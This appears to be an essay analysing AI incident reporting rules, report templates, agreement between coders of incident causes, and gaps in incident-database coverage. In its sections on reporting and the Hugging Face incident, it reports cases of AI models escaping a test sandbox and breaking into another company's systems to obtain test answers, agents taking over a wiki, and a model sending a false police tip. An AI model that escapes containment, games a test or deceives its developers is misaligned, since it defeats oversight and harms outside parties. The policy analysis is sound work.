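The Commission's draft guidance treats an indirect link between an AI system and a serious harm as enough to require a report, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). A provider therefore has to judge whether its system contributed to the harm, but it can report before it knows why the system failed. The furniture retailer would almost certainly not have to report its chatbot's false promise, because one unpaid refund isn't serious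 harm to property.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds involve actual harm: a death or injury because an outsider stole or altered a model, a death or injury because the developer lost control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

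An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had its own thresholds, but the final version adopts California's definition. Illinois also uses that definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a shorter reporting deadline, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

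| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73, high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| EU Article 55, general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 2 August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
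| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The duty to report under Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026, but it may have no high-risk systems to apply to until the rules defining them take effect. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended Act, gives that date as the general starting date and doesn't list Article 73 among the exceptions. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set out most of their providers' obligations. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

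Short deadlines also don't guarantee that incidents are reported quickly. In a case Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October, so most of the delay came before the company knew about the incident.

### Where the cause goes on the forms

The Commission published a draft template for high-risk systems in September 2025, called *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). The provider classifies the harm by ticking boxes, with eight choices that include death and harm to the environment. There are no boxes for the cause, which the provider instead describes in its own words at three points:

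- in the description of the incident, which should cover what went wrong, the effects and "likely causality";
- in the preliminary findings, for initial and follow-up reports;
- in the evaluation of possible root causes, for the final report.

The template doesn't mark fields as mandatory or optional, but in the incident description, "if applicable" appears after what went wrong and the effects, and not after the likely causality. Providers therefore seem to have to offer some explanation of the cause from the start. The template also has separate spaces for the dates when the incident happened, when it was detected and when the provider realised it had to report it, so a regulator could spot a delay like the one in Philadelphia.

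The form for general-purpose models covers causes in more detail. The Commission published it on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. It follows a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with Article 55. A law firm's summary, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, lists nine items of information, seven of which belong in the first report. These seven include the harm, the model involved and the chain of events that led to the incident. The developer must note any information it doesn't yet have.

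The other two items can come later. One is a root cause analysis, in which the developer describes the model's outputs and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. The other covers patterns found in monitoring that are probably connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. Developers update the report every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and the complete final report is due within 60 days after that.

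This root cause analysis would provide much of the evidence that Ezell and colleagues say investigators need. But act legal's summary doesn't include training data or feedback among its examples of contributing factors, so a developer might concentrate on the prompt and the broken safeguard and omit a training artefact. The request for the analysis also comes from the code rather than from Article 55, which requires only "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", so a developer that hasn't signed the code has no explicit duty to analyse the root cause.

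OpenAI's first account of GPT-4o's flattery was incomplete, which suggests that it is sensible to ask for the full explanation later. If a company had to give a definitive cause within 15 days, it would often guess.

The American state laws require much less. Arnold and Llerena write that they require little more than the date and a brief summary, so a developer can comply without naming a cause. Federal guidance from October 2026 calls for a root cause analysis and an after-action report, but it is voluntary. According to Hoefer, it covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An incident doesn't qualify if its primary cause was actions that an attacker directed, for example through prompt injection, so developers must establish part of the cause to know whether the guidance applies.

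### Free text or fixed categories

If a European agency used a home-care algorithm with the same errors as the one in Arkansas, the provider would tick the box for fundamental rights. Its final report might also explain the errors, which in Arkansas emerged only through a lawsuit.

Free text suits a single case like this, but it makes causes hard to count across reports. If ten companies left outdated instructions in a system prompt, one might call the cause a configuration fault, another human error and a third a gap in its review process. Someone would have to read and code all ten reports to find the pattern. A list of causes beside the text box would help if companies could choose more than one and mark each as known or suspected. Companies might still choose the least embarrassing category, but a regulator could check their choice against the text.

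*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares the fields in the AIID and the AIAAIC repository and proposes a common schema of 30 fields. Six of these are missing from both databases: the application's version, the incident's severity, its causes, and three kinds of harm (to property, mental health and human rights).

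For telecoms, energy and similar networks, the schema adds four categories of cause: AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance errors, security vulnerabilities and human-related AI errors. These would separate two of the possible causes in the sofa case, since the leftover Christmas offer would be a misconfiguration and the missing policy lookup would be a design flaw, which is classed as a human-related error. The supplier's tuning has no obvious category, because none covers training. "Predictive maintenance error", with examples such as a missed alert, describes a failure that could result from poor training data or a wrong setting. The schema also has no equivalent of GMF's confidence modifier.

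Sidhu and colleagues at CSET instead propose a standard report covering the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the affected parties and the surrounding context. None of these is a field for the cause, but an investigator would use the technical data and context to find it. This fits another CSET recommendation, an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. The company would supply the facts, and the agency, which has no stake in the answer, would decide on the cause.

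The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria and uses the same definition of an incident as the OECD's news monitor. It is meant as a benchmark across countries and sectors, so companies have no legal duty to follow it unless a government adopts it. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) said it would try to align its monitoring with the framework "wherever possible".

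| Form or proposal | Where a cause would appear | Format | Stage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Likely causality, preliminary findings, root causes | Free text | First report, follow-ups, final report | Draft template |
| EU, general-purpose models | Chain of events, root cause analysis | Written description | First report, then by the final report | Voluntary code |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only in the summary, if at all | Brief text | First report | Law |
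| CSET | Inferred from technical data and context | No cause field | Not specified | Proposal |
| Agarwal and Nene | A field for causes | Four categories for infrastructure | Not specified | Proposal |

### Who can read the reports

These reports mostly go to officials, not the public. *Article 73 reporting of serious incidents* requires a national authority that learns of a serious incident involving a high-risk system to notify the European Commission immediately. Arnold and Llerena add that the AI Act allows the EU to share information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, though the office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

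Even basic facts about a report can stay secret. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about AI agents that took over a disused German wiki. According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the Commission didn't say when the report arrived or which article of the Act it came under. A researcher who wanted to code the cause would have to rely on what OpenAI and journalists had published.

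### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and put the models in a sandbox without internet access. The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently without being told to. They seem to have done it to get the answers to the test.

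Outsiders could see that the sandbox had failed and that the models had sought the answers by unauthorised means, but they needed to know more to judge the causes. Arnold and Llerena ask, among other things, how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the prompts strongly pressured the models to succeed, and how the models differed from released versions. Answers to these questions would help show how much of the fault lay in the deployment configuration and how much in training.

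California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena think each part of that test is open to dispute. Public accounts didn't show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing, and a break-in with limited financial damage is far from a catastrophe. They object that officials often can't settle such points without the information a report is supposed to provide. The objection is convincing because the law requires so little that a lower threshold would add almost no burden for companies.

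OpenAI notified the EU, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this rule applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

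The threshold for harm is also unclear. Hennis doubts that the German wiki case met it, yet OpenAI filed a report. The company did not file one for the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

The AI Office can ask companies for more information than they volunteer. According to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had provided about their incidents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. In its first requests, it asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of, which bears directly on one possible cause. By November, the Commission was also asking how many incidents had happened and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter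 #115*).

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that current rules don't reliably bring incidents to light or ensure that anyone learns from them. The public heard about recent cases from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. The investigations into the Hugging Face breach produced useful lessons, but they were voluntary and too limited to answer every important question. EU rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige developers to routinely share what they learn.

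GovAI's evidence about how incidents are discovered is weaker than its evidence about how they are investigated. Official reports are mostly confidential, so the public would hear about incidents from other sources even if companies reported every one to regulators. California's reporting threshold is a better example, since it allowed a developer not to report a serious break-in. GovAI is right that a form completed by the developer can't replace an outside investigation, because the developer has a stake in the explanation.

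Several of GovAI's seven recommendations would help people learn more about causes. It recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, rules on which data developers must keep, and checks that developers have made the repairs they promised. The EU's code already requires developers to keep incident documentation for at least five years, but that may not help if the original logs were lost before anyone noticed the incident.

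### Near misses, cost and confidentiality

GovAI also wants mandatory reports of near misses. Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies report only mass casualties or enormous losses, governments will learn little they didn't already know. Near misses provide many more cases for learning about a fault, with less harm. They also include cases in which a safeguard worked, and without those a regulator can't tell how often safeguards succeed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident and lists evaluating safety measures as one use of incident data.

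Sidhu and colleagues write that established high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. According to Hennis, the EU's code requires a developer to reassess its whole safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. But under the reporting items listed by act legal, developers tell the AI Office about near misses only when they report a related serious incident.

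Reporting every near miss could produce too many reports to handle. If one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged had been a near miss, the company would have had 9,200 cases to report. Writing a root cause analysis for each would be impractical, and a small regulator couldn't read them all.

Companies may also have to report the same event under several laws. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that European financial firms already report major IT incidents under a separate law. For AI systems in finance, only incidents that involve fundamental rights need an additional report under the AI Act. The Act has a similar limit for medical devices. These limits avoid duplicate paperwork, but someone studying AI failures would have to combine records kept under different laws. For example,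 if a diagnostic tool injures a patient, the company may record the cause on a medical-device form with different fields.

Arnold and Llerena suggest a quick notice followed by a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem. They would also allow anonymous periodic reports that combine many events. These would take much less work, but they could leave out the details needed to connect causes with effects. If a company reports only that it had 400 near misses and 150 configuration faults in a quarter, nobody can tell which faults led to which near misses. A better compromise would be a short record for each near miss, with a cause category and a confidence modifier, and a full analysis only for the most serious.

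Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a detailed account of a failure can expose trade secrets, help attackers and give lawyers evidence. Under the EU's code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. GovAI proposes trial "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage companies to report early and candidly. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and that cheaper reporting would help. It also warns that there are no standards for analysing an incident afterwards, so even candid reports may be impossible to compare.

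Secrecy also hinders research into causes. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, with asking many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach. Those experts could ask them only because both companies had disclosed the breach. Regulators could protect sensitive details by keeping the full report confidential and publishing a short version after the developer has fixed the flaw. If the short version gave the type of cause and the evidence for it, public databases could add both to their existing records without revealing how to repeat the attack.

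## How far coders agree, and what agreement proves

Companies, regulators and volunteers all use judgement when they choose a category for an incident's cause. Agreement between coders doesn't by itself show that a code is right, and the many published agreement figures that look reassuring come from very different tests.

### The MIT pilot

The MIT tracker uses a language model to label incidents, so its team tested whether models classify them as consistently as experts do. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot with ten incidents from the AIID, one from each of the seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common ones. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research worked separately, read only the database's reports, and followed the same instructions as the model. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed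 on a label for each rating. The team compared the labels from eight language models with the reviewers' agreed labels.

| Labels | Ratings | Main measure | Models with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity, for ten types of harm | 100 | Weighted kappa | Several matched or beat the experts' agreement |
| Risk level under the EU AI Act | 10 | Weighted kappa | Four of the eight scored below zero |
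| Causal: entity, intent and timing | 30 | Exact match | All comfortably beat the experts' agreement |
| Domain | 10 | Exact match | Most were close to the experts' agreement |
| Subdomain | 10 | Exact match | Those that fell short did so by about one incident |

The experts' agreement with each other was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. Both figures are values of *weighted kappa*, a version of Cohen's kappa for categories with a natural order. Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between "negligible" and "catastrophic" as no worse than one between neighbouring levels. The version MIT used squares the gap between two ratings, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one:

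weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between coders / average squared gap expected by chance)

Weighted kappa depends on how far apart two coders' ratings are, while ordinary kappa counts only whether they match. Suppose two coders rate ten incidents, and each gives four incidents a 1, four a 2 and two a 4. They agree on eight. If, on each of the other two, one coder gives a 1 and the other a 2, the average squared gap is 0.2. Chance would give 2.4, so weighted kappa is 0.92. If the two disagreements are between 1 and 4, the average squared gap is 1.8 and weighted kappa falls to 0.25. Ordinary kappa is 0.69 in both cases. The experts' weighted kappa of 0.31 on severity means that their average squared gap was 69 percent of what chance would produce.

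The MIT team concludes that language models can approach the reliability of expert review, but its comparison favours the models because it measured the experts against each other and the models against the consensus. Suppose the two experts choose the same domain for seven of the ten incidents and settle each of the other three by adopting one expert's answer. Each expert then matches the consensus on 8.5 incidents on average. A model that matches it on eight would score above the experts' agreement of seven, but slightly below the average expert when both are measured against the consensus.

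The models had the most trouble with the EU risk level. A score below zero means less agreement than expected by chance. To improve the prompt, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their ratings, especially ratings that differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications. The team tested each clarification alone and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' agreement on all five taxonomies.

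That result needs to be tested on new incidents, because the team developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents it used to score them. A clarification might clear up a confusion that occurs throughout the database, or it might just happen to produce the right answer for one of the ten. Trying several prompts and keeping the best also inflates the score. Suppose seven prompts each classify 60 percent of incidents correctly and make their errors independently. The chance that at least one of them gets eight or more out of ten right is about 72 percent. Real prompts share many of their errors, which lowers that chance, but the best prompt's score will still tend to be too high. For this reason, the MIT AI Risk Repository plans a larger study and a separate set of human-reviewed incidents for checking the tracker.

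### When nearly every answer is the same

The pilot's good result on the causal labels is hard to interpret because exact match doesn't correct for chance agreement. One of the three causal labels is timing, and 97 percent of the incidents with MIT labels on the AIID are post-deployment. Someone who wrote "post-deployment" every time, without reading any reports, would match a careful coder's timing label on nearly all of them.

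Suppose two coders label 1,000 incidents. Each labels 98 percent of them post-deployment, and they agree on 97 percent. Chance agreement is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. Kappa is low because the coders mostly disagree about which incidents are exceptions. Each picks out 20, but only five are the same, so they disagree on 30 of the 35 incidents that at least one of them considers an exception.

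*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in real data. The researchers used a language model to code how companies, courts and regulators responded to incidents, with 32 kinds of response and up to five labels per record. Two annotators then labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers or each other's. For a label called "conflict of interest protections", they agreed on 97 percent of the records. They would have agreed on 96.4 percent by chance, so kappa was only 0.17. These figures imply that both annotators chose the label for one record and only one of them chose it for nine others.

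A low kappa of this kind means that the sample contains little evidence that the coders can recognise the rare category, not that they were careless. Popchanovska and colleagues tried to prevent this by selecting records so that, where possible, each label appeared at least ten times among the model's answers. A test of MIT's timing label could similarly include all 22 incidents labelled pre-deployment on the AIID and a similar number of others. Rarity may also have lowered the experts' score on harm severity, since most incidents probably involve only a few of the ten types of harm.

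Across all 32 kinds of response, kappa between the annotators was 0.76, but they chose exactly the same set of labels for only 81 of the 300 records. Kappa is more relevant to counting responses across thousands of incidents, and the exact-match figure to giving a full account of one incident. Neither figure reflects extraction errors, because the annotators read lists of actions that a model had extracted from news articles, not the articles themselves. In a separate check on 100 articles, a second model judged 86.7 percent of the extracted statements faithful to the source.

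### Published agreement on harms and causes

In most studies, different people code harms and causes in different incidents, so it is hard to tell whether harms or causes are more difficult to code. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison. The study covers 1,331 incidents involving children, and two coders independently labelled both the harm and the main failure. The researchers measured agreement on 150 of the incidents with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa.

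Alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. By convention, a value above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones, so Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failures provisional. The difference between the harm and failure scores is small enough that it could be due to which incidents were sampled.

Coders had particular trouble separating "violation of contextual norms", such as a chatbot discussing adult topics with 13-year-olds, from "governance noncompliance", such as a company keeping children's voice recordings after their parents asked it to delete them. These two labels account for 625 of the 1,331 incidents. The finding that violations of contextual norms are the most common failure therefore depends on a distinction that coders found hard to make.

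At the other extreme, *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports a kappa of 1.00. Bajaj sorted failures of AI systems into six classes, such as infrastructure, integration and safety. An engineer at Meta independently labelled 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all of them. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could still be about 86 percent, which would give a kappa of about 0.82.

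Bajaj also discloses that *Evaluation Blindness* cites a paper the engineer wrote on failures in AI agents. There is no sign that this influenced the labels, and the engineer saw only the class definitions and the incident descriptions. But two specialists on the same subject may share assumptions that a journalist or regulator wouldn't make. Several coders with no connection to Bajaj would better test whether the definitions are clear.

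Some of the two coders' perfect agreement on the 20 cases concerns harm, and some concerns a cause stated in the incident description. Two incidents involved invented legal advice or citations. Bajaj considers the mechanism to be a fault in the model's output and the consequence to be legal liability, and both coders labelled these incidents by the consequence. In a case involving a Waymo car, they chose the evaluation class because the description named a gap in testing as the cause.

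Language models can reach high agreement too. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to code 9,001 incidents. On 100 of these that a human also coded, kappa between the model and the human was 0.92 across the labels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 separately coded a tenth of the incidents. Over three runs, kappa between the two models was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk but 0.66 to 0.84 for the organisation that deployed the system. The comparison with a human is more informative, because the two models come from the same company and may have learned similar mistakes. The labels cover the type of risk, who suffered the harm, where it arose and which organisations were involved, but not the technical cause.

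The table compares these studies with others that report agreement. "Production study" marks research based on companies' operational records or engineers' reports.

| Study | Text that coders read | Categories | Sample | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository, harm severity | AIID reports | Severity of 10 types of harm | 10 incidents | Two experts, independently | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
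| MIT AI Risk Repository, EU risk level | AIID reports | Legal risk levels | 10 incidents | Two experts, independently | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| Jiao and colleagues, harm | Public reports | 11 harm categories for individuals, 11 for society | 150 incidents | Two coders, independently | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues, failure | Public reports | Failure modes in 4 families | 150 incidents | Two coders, independently | Alpha 0.67 |
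| Popchanovska and colleagues | Actions extracted from news by a model | 32 responses | 300 records | Two annotators, independently | Kappa 0.76 |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Database records | 12 breakdowns between agents and people | 139 incidents | Two coders, independently | Kappa 0.74 to 0.93 |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | AIID incidents and a model's answers | 12 pairs of traits | 100 incidents | Two researchers checking the model | Kappa 0.87 |
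| Allmendinger and colleagues | Database records and articles | 24 risk types, plus other labels | 100 incidents | A model and a human | Kappa 0.92 |
| Bajaj | Incident descriptions | 6 failure classes, 5 in the sample | 20 incidents | The author and an engineer, independently | Kappa 1.00 |
| Chen and colleagues (production study) | Internal incident records | 5 root causes | 40% of the incidents; number withheld | Two authors, best of several rounds | Kappa 0.93 |
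| Ranganathan and colleagues (production study) | Postmortems, logs and incident data | 4 root causes | 31 incidents | First labels and independent relabelling | Kappa 0.89 |
| Paul and Nandy (production study) | Postmortems, issue trackers and incident reports | 23 failure modes | 150 incidents | Two researchers, after two rounds of reconciliation | Kappa 0.84 |

A kappa depends on the coding procedure, the number of categories and how common each category is, so the figures can't be used to rank the studies. Agreement on causes was still strikingly higher in the production studies (0.84 to 0.93) than in the study by Jiao and colleagues (0.67). Part of the gap probably comes from procedure, such as reporting the best of several rounds.

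The source text is probably the larger reason. Coders in the production studies usually categorized a cause that an engineer had already identified, whereas someone working from a news story has to infer the cause first. Chen and colleagues found almost the same agreement on symptoms (kappa 0.92) as on causes (0.93). This suggests that the difficulty in coding causes comes from having to guess them, and that causes aren't inherently harder to code than events.

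### Security records and news stories

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, went beyond agreement and checked labels against a reviewer's judgement. OWASP's Top 10 is a list of the main security risks in software built on language models. To find out whether experts' ranking of these risks matches what happens in practice, they had three language models label 6,639 incidents with 20 candidate risks. Of these incidents, 6,297 came from security databases and are recorded as technical advisories and notes on software fixes. The other 342 came from AIAAIC and read like news summaries.

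A label's estimated *precision*, the share of its uses that were correct, was 93 percent for prompt injection but only 13 percent for weaknesses in vector and embedding systems, the databases that store text as lists of numbers. The models often confused those weaknesses with poisoned data. They also had trouble distinguishing attacks that expose a system's hidden instructions from attacks that override them, partly because many attackers expose the instructions in order to override them. So even technical source text doesn't guarantee good labels when the categories overlap.

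The labels for news-style records are less certain, but nobody has shown that they are worse. All 323 dedicated precision checks were on security records. Lambros and Wilson had no measurements for the AIAAIC records, so their statistical model treated every precision from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. This uncertainty affects their results for misinformation, which ranks second in the incident data but thirteenth among the experts, because the second-place rank depends heavily on AIAAIC records. It is reasonable to expect lower precision for news summaries, since they seldom describe a mechanism, but testing this would require a hand-checked sample.

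The reviewer's judgement isn't an independent standard either. The reviewer, who is also the project's author, alone decided the correct labels for 1,200 incidents. When labelling them without seeing the models' votes, the reviewer disagreed with the models' consensus 75 percent of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer overruled the consensus on 553 incidents, or 46 percent. This suggests that the reviewer switched to the models' answer in about 350 cases. Some switches may have corrected the reviewer's mistakes, but others may reflect deference to the models. A second reviewer who never saw the votes would help distinguish corrections from deference. The paper's headline kappa of 0.20 compares the experts' ranking with the incident ranking, so it doesn't measure agreement between coders.

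### Agreeing on the wrong cause

Suppose two coders read newspaper stories about 100 chatbots that made false promises, and must attribute each failure to either the model's training or the product's design. In 60 of the stories the chatbot sounds eager to please, and both coders tend to blame training for those and design for the rest. They agree on 96 incidents, and kappa is 0.92. Investigators later find from the companies' files that training was at fault in half of the 60 cases and half of the other 40, so the chatbot's tone was unrelated to the cause. Each coder is right about half the time, the same rate expected from guessing.

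The coders agreed because they noticed the same misleading clue. A third coder or a language model reading the same stories would probably have made the same mistakes. Running the model again wouldn't help, because it can repeat an error as consistently as a correct answer. In the MIT pilot, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94 percent of the time when it rated an incident repeatedly.

Bajaj includes a similar case with far worse consequences. The UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system produced false discrepancies in branch accounts, and auditors treated its output as correct. As a result, more than 700 people who ran branches were wrongly prosecuted. Many people could agree that money was missing because they all relied on the same faulty record.

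Coding rules can also raise agreement without making the codes more useful. Jiao and colleagues describe an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Their rule is to choose the failure closest to the harm, and they code this case as a reliability failure. They mention that nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded, but they don't count that as a failure mode. Two coders who follow the rule will probably agree, but a school trying to prevent a repeat might do better to add a human check before police respond than to wait for a detector that never makes mistakes.

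Agreement between coders is worth measuring because it limits how accurate their codes can be. If a scheme allows only one cause per incident, two coders who disagree can't both be right, so the average accuracy of two coders who agree on 70 percent of incidents can be at most 85 percent. Higher agreement raises that limit but doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy.

### Testing codes against later findings

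A direct test of accuracy would compare causes coded from early news coverage with causes that somebody established later. It could run in four steps:

1. Choose incidents for which a court, a regulator or the company later published a detailed finding about the cause.
2. Give coders only the reports from before that finding, and have them record causes with a confidence modifier.
3. Have different people code the later finding with the same categories.
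4. Compare the two sets of codes, separately for each category and each level of confidence.

The last step would test whether coders' stated confidence is justified. Under GMF's definitions, "known" causes should almost always be right and "potential" causes should be right more than half the time. The results might also show that outsiders can identify some causes well, such as a missing barrier between an agent and live data, and others badly, such as a fault in training. Researchers could then keep the reliable categories and drop the rest.

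The AIID already stores publication dates, so it should be possible to separate early reports from later ones. There may also be plenty of suitable incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues found that 482 of the 1,127 AIID records they classified mentioned some kind of investigation, though many of those investigations probably never led to a published cause. With 100 suitable incidents, a measured accuracy of 60 percent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, precise enough to tell useful codes from guesses.

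Incidents with published findings aren't typical, because investigators concentrate on serious harm and famous companies. The findings can also be wrong or self-serving, and there may be few of them because candid accounts carry legal risk. Still, according to a note from the AI Incident Database, many companies collect user complaints and bug reports without calling them records of harm.

A company could use those complaints for an easier test. It could take past failures whose causes its engineers had established, give outside coders only the users' complaints, and publish how often the coders found the right cause. It could do this without naming customers or describing the failures in detail. The test should include failures like Paul and Nandy's case of the mismatched document index, where users saw only fluent wrong answers.

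Researchers could also create failures with known causes. Paul and Nandy built a six-component system and introduced 23 faults, one for each failure mode in their taxonomy, to test ways of limiting damage. Someone could write a short news-style account of what a user would see after each fault and ask coders to name the fault. The accounts would be artificial, but the right answers would be known.

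Researchers who test a language model on real incidents would also have to choose incidents whose causes became public only after the model's training data ended. Otherwise, the training data might include the later finding, and the model could appear to infer the cause from the early reports when it was only repeating that finding.

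## Coverage, and what can be learned from each kind of database

Most AI failures never enter an incident database, so even a coder who always identified the right cause could not code them. For a failure to be recorded, someone has to notice the harm, realise that an AI system played a part and tell people outside the company. A journalist, court or researcher then has to publish an account, a contributor has to find and submit it, and an editor has to accept it.

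### What gets lost on the way

*A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes this path as a funnel in which the biases at each step multiply. A chatbot reply that shocks American users and spreads on social media will probably reach a database, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist takes up the story, and the lender may replace the model before anyone describes the pattern.

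Most cases can be lost at a single step, such as reporting. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. Finding published accounts also depends on a small number of people. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the AIID, and 123 named contributors made 84 percent of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read.

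Suppose, with invented numbers, that shop chatbots handle ten million refund conversations a year and make a false promise in one of every thousand. In the second year a consumer group opens a complaints page, so three times as many customers complain. In the third year the page stays open and the shops halve the error rate.

| Step | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots make false promises | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
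| Customers notice (40%) | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Customers tell someone outside the shop (5%, then 15%) | 200 | 600 | 300 |
| News outlets report the case (20%) | 40 | 120 | 60 |
| Contributors find and submit the story (50%) | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Editors admit it as an incident (80%) | 16 | 48 | 24 |

The number of records triples in the second year although the chatbots are no worse. In the third year they are twice as good as at the start, yet the database gains 50 percent more records than it did in the first.

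This has happened in aviation. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports from people who work in aviation. After air traffic controllers gained a new reporting channel, their reports rose from about 1 percent of ASRS's annual intake to about 10 percent in 2010 and 2011, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. The new channel is a much more likely explanation than a sudden tenfold rise in controllers' mistakes.

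A database can also miss a real increase in incidents. US rules require companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 526 such reports for 2024 and 975 for 2025. When they searched the AIID for injuries or damage involving these cars, they found four incidents for each year. Most of the extra crashes damaged only property, and such crashes seldom make the news.

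### Which incidents coders can use

A researcher who studies causes has to leave out more incidents than one who studies events, because coders need technical detail that many records lack. Suppose a database gains 60 chatbot incidents a year, 20 caused by design faults, 20 by training faults and 20 by faults in the system prompt. Coders can often recognise a design fault from outside the company, but seldom a training fault. If several companies then start publishing their system prompts, as xAI did with Grok's in 2025, prompt faults become much easier to identify.

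| True cause | Incidents each year | Coded before prompts are public | Coded afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design choice | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Training artefact | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Deployment configuration | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | 16 | 28 |
| Share due to configuration | 33% | 25% | 57% |

Configuration appears to have become the main cause, though it causes a third of the incidents throughout. A researcher can guard against this error by including the uncoded incidents in the calculation. After the change, coders attribute 16 of the 60 incidents to configuration and leave 32 uncoded. Configuration therefore accounts for 57 percent of the 28 coded incidents, which is well above its true share. If the existing codes are right, the share among all 60 is between 16 and 48 incidents, or 27 to 80 percent. That range is too wide to help an engineer much, but it does contain the true share.

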